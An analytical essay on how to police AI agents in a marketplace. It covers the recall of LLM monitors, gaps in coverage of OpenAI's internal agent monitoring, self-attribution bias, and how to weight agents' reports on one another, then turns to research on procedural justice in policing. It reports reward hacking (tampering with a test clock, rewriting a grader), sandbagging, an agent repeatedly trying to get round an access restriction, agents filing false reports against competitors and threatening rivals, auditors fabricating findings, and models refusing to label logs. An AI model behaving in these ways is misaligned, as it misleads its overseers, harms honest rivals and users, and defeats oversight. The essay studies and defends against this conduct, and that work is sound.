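To measure recall, researchers need sessions in which they already know who broke the rules. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compiled 10,919 transcripts, each recording one agent's attempt at one of 403 software and research tasks. Its staff and contractors reviewed 2,690 of them and found 1,014 benign and 1,676 containing behaviour of concern. The main categories were reward hacking, where an agent gets a good score by exploiting the task in an unintended way, and sandbagging, where it deliberately performs below its ability. METR then used language models as monitors to rate the transcripts. It estimated that its staff could cope with a false positive rate of about 5 per cent, and at that rate the best monitors caught 87 per cent of the reward hacking and 78 per cent of the sandbagging.

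The political scientists Hall and Thompson (2026) repeated METR's test in October 2026 for *How reliably can AI audit AI?* By then, METR had warned of errors by the AI analysts it used to investigate a break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Hall and Thompson used a prompt close to METR's and tested GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano, as METR had, along with the newer GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. They call these models auditors, though the models did the job of a monitor. At a 5 per cent false positive rate, the strongest auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and around 80 per cent of the sandbagging.

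OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* reports detection rates of 98 per cent for reward hacking, with GPT-5 as the monitor, and 71 to 81 per cent for sandbagging. GPT-5 was also METR's best monitor a year earlier, so a newer model cannot explain the improvement on METR's 87 per cent. METR had only 103 natural examples of reward hacking and warned that its estimates were noisy, so an operator shouldn't plan around the difference between 87 and 98 per cent.

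Some of the missed violations were obvious. In one of METR's examples, an agent tampered with the clock that timed its test, and the monitor, o4-mini, gave the transcript a suspicion score of zero and praised the agent's legitimate improvements. By contrast, in a case that Hall and Thompson describe, an agent changed the function that graded its work so that the work would always pass, and every auditor caught it. A monitor with high average recall may therefore still miss the cases a person would find most obvious.

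The sandbagging figures need more caution because METR staged those cases. It instructed Claude 3.7 Sonnet to underperform, then had another model edit the reasoning to remove references to the instruction. METR found no severe natural examples, and expects that real sandbagging could be impossible to see in a single transcript. When METR hid the agents' reasoning from the monitors, detection of reward hacking barely changed, but detection of sandbagging got noticeably worse. In a marketplace, an outside firm may refuse to share its agent's reasoning, and the operator would then see what the agent did but have less evidence of why.

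These data also cannot show that a monitor is good enough for the high threshold. On 1,014 benign transcripts, a 5 per cent false positive rate would produce about 51 false alarms, but a 0.1 per cent rate would produce about one, and could easily produce none or three by chance. An operator would need about 3,000 compliant sessions without a single false alarm to be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below 0.1 per cent. METR's other 8,229 transcripts are unsuitable for this test because nobody reviewed them individually. METR estimates that about 6 per cent of their benign labels are wrong, so even a perfect monitor would appear to have a false positive rate of about 6 per cent. The marketplace would have to check several thousand of its own compliant sessions by hand before it could rely on automatic suspensions.

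Hall and Thompson also tried Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, but both refused to label the logs. They suspect that a different prompt would have solved this, but kept theirs so that their results would be comparable with METR's. When a monitor refuses to label a session that contains a violation, the violation is missed unless another monitor reviews the session. If the marketplace's monitor refused one session in ten and had 98 per cent recall on the rest, its overall recall would be about 88 per cent if refusals were equally common in violating and compliant sessions. It would probably be lower, since a record of misconduct seems more likely to trigger a refusal than a record of routine trading. The operator should therefore count refusals, and test for them again whenever it changes the model.

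Both METR and Hall and Thompson had their monitors judge individual transcripts. In *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces*, Stein, Brown and colleagues point out that such monitors miss failures visible only across several transcripts. Price collusion is one such failure, so a monitor could have excellent recall on single transcripts and still miss the most expensive violation in the marketplace.

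### Counting violations without catching them all

Hall and Thompson conclude that the auditors they tested don't look feasible where catching nearly every violation is very important, because false alarms increase as recall rises. OpenTools gives 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches, a precision of 40 per cent. A monitor with 98 per cent recall and a 5 per cent false positive rate would reach that precision only if about 3.3 per cent of sessions contained violations, more than six times the rate assumed for the marketplace.

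They find the same auditors extremely useful for estimating prevalence, meaning how common misconduct is. An estimate can tolerate mistakes about individual sessions as long as the operator knows how often the mistakes occur. It can then correct for them:

share of violating sessions = (share flagged − false positive rate) ÷ (recall − false positive rate)

In the marketplace, the monitor flags 5.465 per cent of sessions at the low threshold. Subtracting the false alarm rate of 5 per cent leaves 0.465 per cent. Dividing that by 0.93, the difference between the detection rate and the false alarm rate, gives the correct violation rate of 0.5 per cent, even though most of the flags were wrong.

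When violations are rare, the correction is sensitive to small errors in the assumed false positive rate. If the operator believed the rate was 5 per cent and it was actually 5.3, the operator would report a prevalence of 0.5 per cent when the true figure was about 0.18. Human reviewers can avoid this by checking a random sample of the flags. In a sample of 1,000, they would find about 90 real violations, from which the operator could estimate that the monitor had caught between roughly 3,900 and 5,900 in all. One reviewer could check the sample in about half a month, whereas reading every flag would take 28 reviewers. The operator could use the result to tell a regulator whether violations were increasing, but not to suspend any particular seller.

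### What OpenAI's monitor has and has not established

OpenAI's monitoring of its internal coding agents has produced the largest published set of results from real work. According to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026), the system had run for five months and covered tens of millions of agent sessions by March 2026. No real session triggered the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for conduct such as coherent scheming, where a model secretly pursues its own aims. About 1,000 sessions triggered moderate-severity alerts, many because OpenAI staff were testing the system. The monitor flagged every session that employees had separately reported, and found others that might have escaped notice.

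A total of 1,000 moderate alerts in 20 million sessions would be one alert per 20,000 sessions. Even if every one had been wrong, the false positive rate at that severity would have been only 0.005 per cent. A 5 per cent rate would have produced a million false alarms. OpenAI evidently sets a very high threshold for these alerts, which keeps the work manageable for its reviewers.

The figures give much less information about recall. A monitor would produce 1,000 alerts whether it caught all of 1,000 real violations or a tenth of 10,000. IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI acknowledged it cannot yet confidently measure the rate of missed violations in open-ended real traffic. The monitor performed perfectly in a separate test where an agent tried to sabotage code changes, but OpenAI noted that the test was easier than real work in several respects.

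Comparing a monitor's detections with employees' reports can overstate its recall, because employees are more likely to notice conspicuous violations, which are also the easiest for a monitor to catch. Suppose there were 1,000 conspicuous violations and 1,000 hidden ones, and employees reported 50 of the conspicuous ones. A monitor that caught every conspicuous violation and no hidden ones would catch all 50 reported violations, but its recall would be only 50 per cent. The comparison is also less reliable when there are few reports. If employees had reported 20 violations and the monitor had caught all 20, it might still miss one in seven violations of the kind that employees notice.

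Reviewers can find missed violations by reading a random sample of unflagged sessions, but this becomes very slow when misses are rare. At the marketplace's low threshold, a reviewer would have to read about 9,500 unflagged sessions to find one missed violation. At the high threshold, the reviewer would have to read only about 500, so sampling is practical. Operators of more sensitive monitors also have to plant known violations.

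OpenAI's record also shows why a flag shouldn't be taken as proof of who was at fault. In one case that IT Brief UK describes, an agent repeatedly tried to get round an access restriction before complying. OpenAI investigated and found that the wording of its own instructions had encouraged the behaviour. It rewrote them, and similar incidents became less frequent but didn't stop. If the marketplace's rules or tools similarly encouraged agents to commit violations, a count of flags would overstate the sellers' fault.

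Later evidence cast doubt on how much traffic OpenAI's system covered. Rein and Kaufman (2026), in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, describe a three-week exercise by staff from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. The staff had access to OpenAI's code and monitor settings, and examined the system as it was up to and including 21 July. Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026) reports METR's estimate that the system covered roughly 75 to 94 per cent of internal agent traffic. In the spring, OpenAI had reported 99.9 per cent coverage for coding agents. The two figures may not measure the same traffic, and OpenAI was expanding the system during the exercise. METR's staff also found new vulnerabilities. OpenAI told METR that it had since patched those affecting its production safeguards,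 but METR had not checked this.

Gaps in coverage reduce the share of violations a monitor catches. A monitor with 98 per cent recall on the sessions it reads, but which reads only three quarters of them, catches about 74 per cent of all violations if they are spread evenly, and fewer if they are concentrated in the sessions it doesn't read. An operator that publishes its monitor's recall should therefore publish its coverage too, and measure both again as agents change. In its pre-deployment testing, the UK's AI Security Institute found that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

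OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists the layers of monitoring the company was using by the end of October: probes that read a model's internal activations, a model that reviews the session, an agent that investigates, a further automated investigation and a human response. Layers can ease the trade-off between the marketplace's two thresholds. Suppose a second monitor examines everything flagged at the low threshold, and upholds the flag on 90 per cent of the real violations but only 2 per cent of the false alarms. That leaves 4,410 violations and 995 compliant sessions flagged. The marketplace would wrongly flag no more sellers than at the high threshold, and would catch 1,410 more violations. This works only if the second monitor doesn't repeat the first one's mistakes.

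### When a model judges its own actions

Developers often add a second check by asking the agent whether what it just did was safe or correct, because this is simple to add and can cost less than starting a new conversation. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, tested ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI and found that such checks can be unreliable. The bias is a model's tendency to rate an action as safer or more correct when the conversation implies that the action was its own.

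The study compared ratings of the same action in different positions in a conversation. In the baseline condition, the model saw the action in a fresh context, presented as something a user had supplied. In the other conditions, the action appeared in one of the model's own turns, and the model rated it either in the same response or in a later one.

The clearest result comes from a coding task in which models wrote fixes for software faults and then rated whether the fixes were correct. The researchers checked the ratings by running each project's tests. They measured discrimination, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen working fix above a randomly chosen faulty one, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Discrimination was 0.99 when the model rated its fix in a fresh context, 0.92 when it did so in a later response, and 0.89 when it did so in the same response.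 The model therefore ranked about 1 pair in 100 in the wrong order in a fresh context, compared with 11 in 100 in the same response.

Ratings rose more for the faulty fixes than for the working ones, and the faulty fixes accounted for most of the damage. In another task, the bias made a model five times as likely to approve a code change that followed planted malicious instructions. In a simulation involving confidential email, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a leak at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh context and at 0 when the leak was its own. The opposite reversal also occurred, but five to ten times less often.

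Telling a model that it had written the code made little difference, typically less than half a point out of ten. The bias appeared when the structure of the conversation implied that the model was the author, and it was strongest when the model had in fact produced the action. Letting one model reason more before answering didn't reliably reduce the bias.

For the same reason, developers overstate a monitor's reliability when they test it, as they usually do, on a fixed set of actions by people or other models. When Khullar and colleagues placed another model's code in the monitor's own part of the conversation, discrimination stayed at 0.99. A developer who ran only that test would expect 0.99, choose a threshold accordingly, and then get 0.89 once the monitor began judging its own work. The test has to use actions the monitored model has just generated, in the format the working system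 will use.

The fall to 0.89 applies only to the coding task, because the other tasks had no objective record of the right answer. The tasks were also short and simple, and the bias didn't appear in every combination of model and task. Khullar and colleagues consider these particular failures relatively easy to avoid by moving the record into a new context. An enforcer that reads sellers' transcripts from outside already does this. The marketplace would face the bias if it let sellers' agents certify their own compliance to save money.

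### Which model should watch which

Any monitor therefore needs at least a fresh context, but it may still share other weaknesses with the agent it checks. Khullar and colleagues cite earlier research in which language models favoured their own outputs and those of related models. A monitor from a different developer should reduce this favouritism, and is less likely to have acquired the same blind spots in training. But it also has to be capable enough to understand what it reads. OpenAI uses a mix of powerful and older monitors, which adds some variety without depending on a weak one, though all of them come from the same company.

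The marketplace can't choose a monitor unrelated to all the agents, because its sellers' agents run on models from every major developer. It could send each session to a monitor from a different model family than the seller's agent, but then sellers would face different standards. If one seller's monitor had a false positive rate of 5 per cent and its rival's had 1 per cent, the first seller would receive five times as many false flags for the same conduct. That would breach neutrality, even if the operator had matched monitors to agents for a good reason.

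A fairer arrangement is to have the same two monitors, from different developers, read every session. Suppose each has 90 per cent recall and a 5 per cent false positive rate, and their errors are independent. If the enforcer acts only when both flag a session, recall falls to 81 per cent, but the false positive rate drops to 0.25 per cent and precision rises from 8 to 62 per cent. If it acts when either flags a session, recall rises to 99 per cent and the false positive rate nearly doubles. The monitors would disagree about some 95,000 sessions a month, so human reviewers could read only a sample of them.

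Agreement between two monitors is most informative when their errors are independent. But models from different companies learn from much of the same text, so they will probably make some of the same mistakes. The operator should measure how often its two monitors are both wrong about the same session before relying on their agreement.

Training can matter as much as the choice of model. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 to investigate other models with planted hidden behaviours. When they rewarded each investigation for how concerning its findings were, or for identifying the planted behaviour, the auditor learned to fabricate alarming findings or to state conclusions it hadn't established. They got better results by having a judge compare pairs of investigations. They also included models without planted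 behaviours, which was necessary to keep false positives low. When these models made up half of the training, the auditor matched the much larger Claude Opus 4.6 on their overall measure.

A police force that judges officers by their arrests gives them a similar incentive to find offences. The marketplace would create the same incentive if it paid an outside vendor for each violation detected, because the vendor could earn more by lowering the threshold. Lowering it would be less profitable if the contract deducted money for every false flag, as measured on a random sample that the vendor doesn't choose.

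## Acting on reports that agents make about one another

An operator can also learn about violations from the agents it polices, which sometimes see what a monitor can't. If a purchasing agent offers a secret rebate through an outside protocol, the marketplace's monitor never reads the offer, but the seller's agent that receives it can report it. Even if most reports are wrong, they can be useful as long as somebody checks them, because they narrow down which sessions the monitor should read. At the low threshold, about 9 per cent of the monitor's flags were right, because one session in 200 broke a rule. If the monitor read only reported sessions, and one in five of those broke a rule, about 83 per cent of its flags would be right.

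Reports can't replace the monitor, because some violations have no witness who wants them stopped. Two sellers that profit from collusion won't report each other, and the shoppers who overpay can't see it. A report is also an easy way to hurt a competitor. A seller that gets a rival suspended just before a holiday gains customers whether or not the rival did anything wrong. It could even report a rival that the monitor is likely to misjudge, such as one whose wholesale costs have just risen. *Peer-to-Peer Multimedia Sharing based on Social Norms* (2011) warned of a similar problem in file-sharing networks, where users would have an incentive to lie in their reports, either to raise their own reputations or to lower their opponents'.

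*Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) tested whether language models would use reports in this way, and which rules for handling reports would still work if they did.

### Three simulated environments

In the first environment, agents promoted products on a social media platform, and 64 simulated users voted for their favourite posts. In the second, pairs of chatbots answered the same request, and a panel of five simulated users picked the better answer. In the third, agents fished a shared lake, where the stock regrew each round but could collapse if they took too much. Each environment had its own rules, adapted from real ones such as Meta's advertising policies. A run lasted up to 15 rounds. Any agent could report another and give a reason. The only penalty was removal, after which an agent earned nothing more. Agents could not appeal, and lesser penalties might have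 been more proportionate.

Ye and Steinhardt made half the agents in each run misaligned. They fine-tuned some on bad advice and insecure code, which had nothing to do with marketing, fishing or reporting, and gave others one of three prompts. In the mildest prompt, they told the agent to win at all costs. In the next, they hinted that it could use the enforcement system to get rid of competitors, and in the last, they told it to do so with false reports. They tested each of the four kinds of misaligned agent in three environments, and ran each of these 12 settings eight times.

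Ye and Steinhardt began with the simplest rule, under which any report removed its target. With fine-tuned agents, this rule removed compliant agents about as fast as violators in the social media and chatbot environments. The misaligned agents used reports against competitors, although nobody had trained them to. One reported a rival because "it's always good to eliminate competition". A few also sent private messages urging other agents to report someone or threatening a competitor. Ye and Steinhardt found the same pattern of false reports when they repeated the experiment with another developer's model.

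In the fishery, the fine-tuned agents' reports were mostly accurate. A greedy fisher depletes everyone's stock, so even a selfish agent gains by reporting the greedy one. On social media, an agent gains from the removal of any competitor, honest or not. The marketplace's sellers are mostly in the same position as the social media agents, since they compete for the same shoppers. But incentives didn't restrain the agents prompted to win at all costs, which filed so many false reports in the fishery that most agents were gone within three rounds.

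### From removal on report to escalating penalties

The second mechanism checked each report before acting on it. A very small language model read the reported agent's last three rounds of actions and the reporter's stated reason, then decided whether the agent had broken a rule. This helped in nearly every setting, but the operator had to run a check for every report, and an agent whose false report was rejected could file another in the next round.

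The third mechanism removed the reporter whenever the checker rejected its report. This deterred agents from flooding the system, but it treated honest mistakes like lies. If the checker rejected one in ten of an honest agent's reports, some because the agent was wrong and some because the checker was, an agent that filed one report a round would have a 79 per cent chance of removal within 15 rounds. An honest agent that understood this rule would have good reason to report nothing.

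The fourth and fifth mechanisms kept a reputation for each reporter, which estimates how likely its next report is to be valid. Each report adds the reporter's reputation to a suspicion score for the target, and the checker looks at the target only when that score reaches two thirds. After the check, the target's score returns to zero and the reputations of everyone who reported it change. A false report never removes the reporter, but it makes the reporter's later reports count for less. The formula is:

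reputation = (2 + valid reports) ÷ (3 + valid reports + penalty for false reports)

The 2 and the 3 come from treating each newcomer as if it had already filed two valid reports and one false one. A newcomer's reputation is therefore 2/3, which is just enough for a single report to trigger a check.

In the fourth mechanism, the penalty is the number of false reports, so valid and false reports have equal weight. A reporter with three of each has a reputation of 5 ÷ 9, or 0.56. The weakness is that an agent can keep lying indefinitely and maintain its starting reputation if it files two valid reports for every false one.

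Counting each false report three times raises the same reporter's penalty from 3 to 9 and lowers its reputation to 5 ÷ 15, or 0.33. This penalizes lying more heavily, but a reporter can still make up for each false report with a fixed number of valid ones, in this case six. The fifth mechanism therefore penalizes each false report more than the last. The first adds 3 to the penalty, the second adds 6 and the third adds 9, for a total of 18. The reporter's reputation falls to 5 ÷ 24, or 0.21, and it would now take four reports of that weight to trigger a check.

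These differences grow with the number of reports. By Ye and Steinhardt's formulas, an agent that filed 300 reports, valid ones first, could include 100 false ones under equal weighting without dropping below its starting reputation. It could include 42 if each false report counted three times, and 9 with escalation.

Ye and Steinhardt compared the mechanisms by tracking the share of violators and the share of compliant agents that each one removed over the rounds. They turned these shares into a score, where 1 is no better than removing agents at random and higher is better. The table summarises the 12 settings.

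| Mechanism | Lowest score | Highest score | Settings ranked first | Settings ranked first or second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove on report | 0.74 | 3.14 | 0 | 0 |
| Check first | 0.92 | 5.07 | 2 | 3 |
| Punish rejected reports | 0.72 | 6.83 | 5 | 6 |
| Weight by reputation | 1.25 | 7.65 | 1 | 4 |
| Weight with escalating penalties | 1.77 | 4.47 | 4 | 11 |

Punishing agents for rejected reports ranked first five times, more than any other mechanism, but always against agents that had been steered towards using the enforcement system as a weapon. Those agents lied so often that removing them for lying worked well. Against fine-tuned chatbots, it did worse than random removal. In the social media environment with agents prompted only to win, by the end it had removed about as many violators as the escalating mechanism, but roughly twice the share of compliant agents.

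The escalating mechanism was rarely the best by much, but it never did badly. It also used less computing for checks than checking every report in 8 of the 12 settings, although in one it used 71 per cent more. An operator that doesn't know what kind of misconduct to expect should prefer it. This applies to the marketplace, where most sellers are probably honest and would suffer most of the harm from a rule that punished every rejected report.

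Escalation also harms honest reporters, though a 15-round simulation is too short to show it. Ye and Steinhardt prove that the reputation of any agent with a constant share of false reports eventually falls to zero, however small the share. They present this as protection against liars, but it also applies to an honest agent that is wrong one time in 20. That agent's reputation would first drop below its starting level at its sixth mistake, after about 120 reports, and would stay below it from the seventh. The marketplace would gradually stop acting on what its most active honest agents report. It could prevent this by letting rejected reports expire after a few months, though that would also help a patient liar.

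### What the simulations leave out

Half the agents in these simulations were misaligned, far more than an operator would expect in an ordinary marketplace. Suppose a mechanism removes 60 per cent of violators and 15 per cent of compliant agents. It removes four violators for every compliant agent if half the agents are violators, but nearly five compliant agents for every violator if only one in 20 is. Good results in the simulations therefore don't show that it is safe to remove sellers based on a report and a quick automated check.

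Compliant agents can also become violators, so dividing agents into good and bad is too simple. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents that could cheat on a task to pass an automated check. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94 per cent cheated too. Most agents copied the cheat even when it was labelled as rejected. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. Removing a violator may therefore come too late if other agents have seen what it did. An operator that announces a removal should tell other agents which rule the violator broke, but not how it broke it.

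Agents in the simulations also kept one identity throughout. In a marketplace, a deployer whose agent had lost its reputation could register a new agent, which would start with a reputation of 2/3. The deployer could also run 20 agents and have them all report the same rival. Attaching reputation to the deployer, and counting all reports from one deployer as a single report, would make both tactics harder.

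AI systems made the important judgements in the simulations. The small checker saw only recent visible actions, so it would miss collusion that developed slowly. It also read the reporter's stated reason, so a dishonest agent could mislead it or plant instructions for it. Ye and Steinhardt did not test such attacks. A second model, GPT-5 mini, decided afterwards which agents had broken the rules. It agreed with a more capable judge on 81 to 89 per cent of agents, but missed between a fifth and a quarter of the violators that the stronger judge found. Some of the reports that the study counted as false were therefore probably correct.

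The experiments also provide little evidence of how often agents would report without encouragement, because every agent's instructions described reporting violations as its responsibility. Even with those instructions, chatbots in early trials rarely considered reporting, so Ye and Steinhardt added a reminder. To get more reports, *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) proposes a bounty for agents that flag collusion, payable only after an overseer verifies the report. But a bounty also rewards a false report that fools the overseer. If filing is free, an agent can make money by accusing everyone, so an operator that pays bounties also needs a penalty for false reports.

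Agents do sometimes report misconduct unprompted. Google DeepMind set 100 Gemini agents to work on 71 mathematical conjectures, and one of them found a flaw in the program that checked their proofs. Fake solutions then spread through a shared library to the remaining problems in 27 minutes, according to the technology site tbreak. Constantin (2026), in *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them*, reports that about a quarter of the agents blew the whistle. Paglieri and colleagues (2026), in *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms*, found that 62 of the 100 never learned of the flaw, so roughly two thirds of those that knew about it objected. One agent filed formal bug reports demanding disqualifications and stopped work in protest. Nobody read its complaints during the run, because the researchers had set up the complaints channel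 only as a log to study afterwards. An operator that invites reports needs to process them as fast as violations spread, which in this case meant within minutes.

### When models can punish one another

An operator could let agents penalize one another directly, which would save it the work of checking their reports. People often do this well in experiments. In a public goods game, players decide how much of their money to put into a shared pot that benefits everyone equally, so each is tempted to contribute nothing and benefit from what the others put in. Contributions usually decline over time, but they rise if players can pay to fine one another.

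The option to fine other players has raised cooperation among people in experiments, but not reliably among language models. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, gave this option to six sizes of the Qwen 2.5 model. In the human experiments used for comparison, fines raised final contributions by about 12 tokens out of 20. Among the models, contributions fell at every size, by between 0.25 and 2.32 tokens. Three of the six sizes mostly fined the players who had contributed most. Researchers call this antisocial punishment, and *Statistical physics of human cooperation* (2017) notes that people can use it to protect themselves against potential competitors. The models did not seem to be acting strategically or taking revenge, because the fines they received in one round had almost no relation to the fines they imposed in the next. The largest model fined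 low contributors instead. Teo says the finding about whom the models fined needs replication, because it changed with model size and with the wording of the instructions.

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, let models choose each round between a group that allowed fines and rewards and a group that allowed neither. People in the original experiment imposed 1.66 punishments for every reward, while every model gave more rewards than punishments, with between 0 and 0.88 punishments per reward. This didn't necessarily hurt cooperation. Llama 3.3 contributed slightly more than people did and nearly always chose the group with sanctions. But o1-mini, a model trained to reason at length before answering, chose that group only 28 per cent of the time and usually contributed little or nothing. Much more capable models have since replaced all of these, so the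 results are better evidence that the choice of model matters than of what a current model would do.

Models punish more reliably when someone tells them whom to punish. In *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (2025), agents accurately followed the punishment strategies they were assigned, and cooperation took over when the penalties were explicit and high. This shows that models can carry out a sanctioning policy, but not that they would choose a good one. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) found that cooperation over a shared fishery collapsed faster without punishment, but this test used simple rule-following programs. The study's language models could also punish, but the researchers didn't test them without that power, so its effect on them is unknown.

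Unlike individual punishment, voting stops one dishonest agent from removing a rival alone, but agents may still vote in their own interest. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, had groups of five agents write and vote on laws for a shared fishery. Some laws expelled a member, usually to reduce demand for fish rather than to punish a violation. When the preview of a law's effects named the member who would be expelled, the law passed only 1.6 per cent of the time. When one model voted on expulsion laws it had written, it approved 85 per cent of those whose preview named another agent and 3 per cent of those whose preview named the model itself.

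Rehm then held one removal law fixed and changed how it appeared on the ballot. The law passed 8 per cent of the time when the preview named the member to be removed, and 55 per cent when the preview showed no effect because the removal would happen only in a later crisis. A gap remained even when voters could read the law's full code. If the marketplace let sellers' agents vote on removing a competitor, the result could depend as much on how the operator worded the ballot as on what the competitor had done.

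## Treating the policed fairly, and whether fairness earns compliance

Monitors and reports help an operator catch agents that have already broken a rule, but some violations escape both. Preventing violations would be better. Heavier penalties are one way to do that, and fairer treatment may be another. Researchers have spent decades studying whether fairer treatment works for the police.

### Tyler's chain and the deterrence account

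In Tyler's theory, people see an authority as legitimate when it treats them fairly, and they obey it because they see it as legitimate. In *Procedural justice and legal compliance*, the criminologists Nagin and Telep (2020) quote the founding premise from his book *Why People Obey the Law*, that people who see legal authorities as more legitimate believe they ought to follow the law "regardless of potential for punishment".

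*Enhancing public trust and police legitimacy during road traffic encounters* (MacQueen and Bradford, 2015) divides the effect of fair treatment into two steps. During an encounter, respect and a chance to speak make people feel fairly treated and more willing to do what the officer asks. Afterwards, the experience improves their general opinion of the police, which makes them more likely to cooperate and obey the law in future. The second step would be more useful to an operator, because it should also encourage compliance when the enforcer isn't monitoring.

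According to deterrence theory, which the economist Gary Becker formalised in 1968, people obey a rule when the chance of being caught, multiplied by the penalty, exceeds what they would gain by breaking it. Suppose a suspension costs a seller in the marketplace $1,000 and collusion would earn it $500. In a product category where the enforcer catches 60 per cent of colluding sellers, the expected penalty is $600 and the seller complies. In a category where it catches only 40 per cent, the expected penalty is $400 and collusion is profitable. On Tyler's account, a seller that accepted the enforcer's authority would not collude in either category.

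Both accounts could be partly true, but one would lead an operator to spend extra money on a better monitor and the other on hearing sellers out.

### Why surveys cannot settle the question

In surveys, people who think the police treat them fairly are consistently more likely to think the police are legitimate and to say they obey the law. Nagin and Telep accept these correlations but see little evidence that they are causal. Someone who grew up respecting the police may remember a traffic stop as fair and also drive within the speed limit, even if the officer's manner made no difference to either.

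People's behavior can also affect how officers treat them. *Procedural Justice Training for Police* (Vaughn, Feigenberg and Luben, 2021) describes a Cincinnati study in which observers of police encounters found that people were more often disrespectful to officers who were disrespectful to them. Hostile drivers provoking curt responses from officers could produce this pattern just as easily.

Experiments avoid this problem by randomly assigning who gets the fairer treatment. In one that Vaughn and colleagues describe, participants watched a video of a simulated traffic stop in which the officer behaved fairly, unfairly or neutrally. Those who saw the fair officer reported more trust in the police, a stronger obligation to obey and more willingness to cooperate. The video caused the differences in their answers, but participants were judging a stranger's traffic stop and didn't have to obey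 anyone themselves. Testing the theory on real encounters requires a field trial.

### Roadside trials in Queensland and Scotland

Police in Queensland, Australia, stop drivers at random for breath tests, and an ordinary test takes well under a minute. Mazerolle, Bennett and colleagues (2012), in *Procedural justice, routine encounters and citizen perceptions of police*, randomly assigned 60 roadblocks to one of two procedures. At 30 of them, officers ran the test as usual. At the other 30, officers worked from a card covering the four elements of procedural justice. They told drivers that the stop was random, explained why drink-driving worried them, asked for suggestions and thanked drivers for their time.

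The researchers gave out 21,000 questionnaires and got 2,762 (13.2 per cent) back. Drivers who had heard the script rated the stop as fairer and were more satisfied with the officer. According to CrimeSolutions' *Queensland Community Engagement Trial (QCET)*, a US government review of the trial, 17.4 per cent of these drivers said the stop had changed their views of the police, compared with 12.5 per cent of those who had not heard the script. The researchers asked only whether drivers' views had changed, so some drivers may have come to think worse of the police.

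The effect on compliance was tiny, at 0.07 standard deviations. If you picked one driver from each group at random, the one who had heard the script would report more compliance about 52 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Compliance here meant that drivers said they had followed the officer's instructions during the stop. The trial did not measure whether anyone drove drunk less often afterwards, which is what Tyler's theory is mostly about.

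MacQueen and Bradford tried to repeat the result in Scotland in the winter of 2013–14. They put the national force's 20 road policing units into matched pairs and randomly chose one unit in each pair to change its approach. Scottish officers can't breath-test at random, so their stops were longer and more varied, and they disliked the idea of a fixed script. Officers in the chosen units instead carried a checklist of messages and gave each driver a leaflet explaining the road safety campaign.

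The changes seem to have backfired. Drivers' ratings of the stops improved over the campaign in the comparison units but not in the units with the new messages, so perceived fairness and satisfaction fell in relative terms. General trust in the police and perceived legitimacy did not change significantly, though all seven of the trial's measures moved in the wrong direction.

This is weak evidence that the messages did harm. Only 816 of 12,431 questionnaires came back, and two comparison units supplied 39 per cent of those. The falls in fairness and satisfaction were significant only at the 10 per cent level, a looser standard than researchers usually accept. But the trial undermines the idea that an authority can improve its standing just by adding fair-sounding words. Many Scottish officers already explained themselves and tried to reassure drivers, and at least 80 per cent of drivers gave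 positive answers to every question about the stop. MacQueen and Bradford suspect that the extra messages made the stops too long, or made officers sound as if they were reciting. They couldn't check whether the stops were too long because they hadn't measured how long they took.

### Training officers in Chicago and at crime hot spots

Chicago's police department trained its officers in procedural justice. It could not train everyone at once, so it randomly assigned each officer a training month. *Optimizing precision in stepped-wedge designs via machine learning and quadratic inference functions* (2026), which reanalyses the data, describes 5,537 officers and 72 possible training months. Officers still waiting for training served as the comparison group for those who had finished it.

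In a study of 8,480 Chicago police officers, procedural justice training was followed by a 10 per cent fall in complaints and a 6.4 per cent fall in use of force over two years, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Procedural justice training reduces police-public conflict in Chicago* (2020). In January 2021, Wood, Tyler and colleagues reported in *Revised findings for "Procedural justice training reduces police use of force"* that a subtle statistical problem had inflated these estimates. Most of the corrected estimates still pointed towards an improvement, but their margins of error typically included no effect or a very small one. The researchers now describe the evidence on force as suggestive and find no statistically significant fall in complaints. Tyler was an author of both the original study and the correction.

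Even the original figures would have left most of Tyler's chain untested, because complaints and the use of force mainly reflect how officers behave. A department could reduce both without anyone becoming more law-abiding.

*Reforming the police through procedural justice training* (Weisburd, Telep and colleagues, 2022) measured every stage of the chain in one trial. The researchers chose 120 hot spots, which were single residential stretches of street with a lot of crime, 40 in each of three American cities (Tucson, Cambridge and Houston). They matched only 28 officers in pairs and randomly chose one of each pair to get 40 hours of procedural justice training, while the other had a half-day on patrol tactics. They randomly assigned half of the hot spots to the officers with procedural justice training and half to the other officers.

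Over the next nine months, observers who didn't know which officers had the training rode along with both groups and recorded 508 interactions. The trained officers gave people more chance to speak, showed more neutrality and respect, and were disrespectful much less often. Their scores for trustworthy motives rose, but not significantly. The trained officers made over 60 per cent fewer arrests than the other group. Their streets averaged 26 recorded crimes during the trial, compared with 31 on the other streets, and after adjustment for earlier crime levels the difference was 14 per cent.

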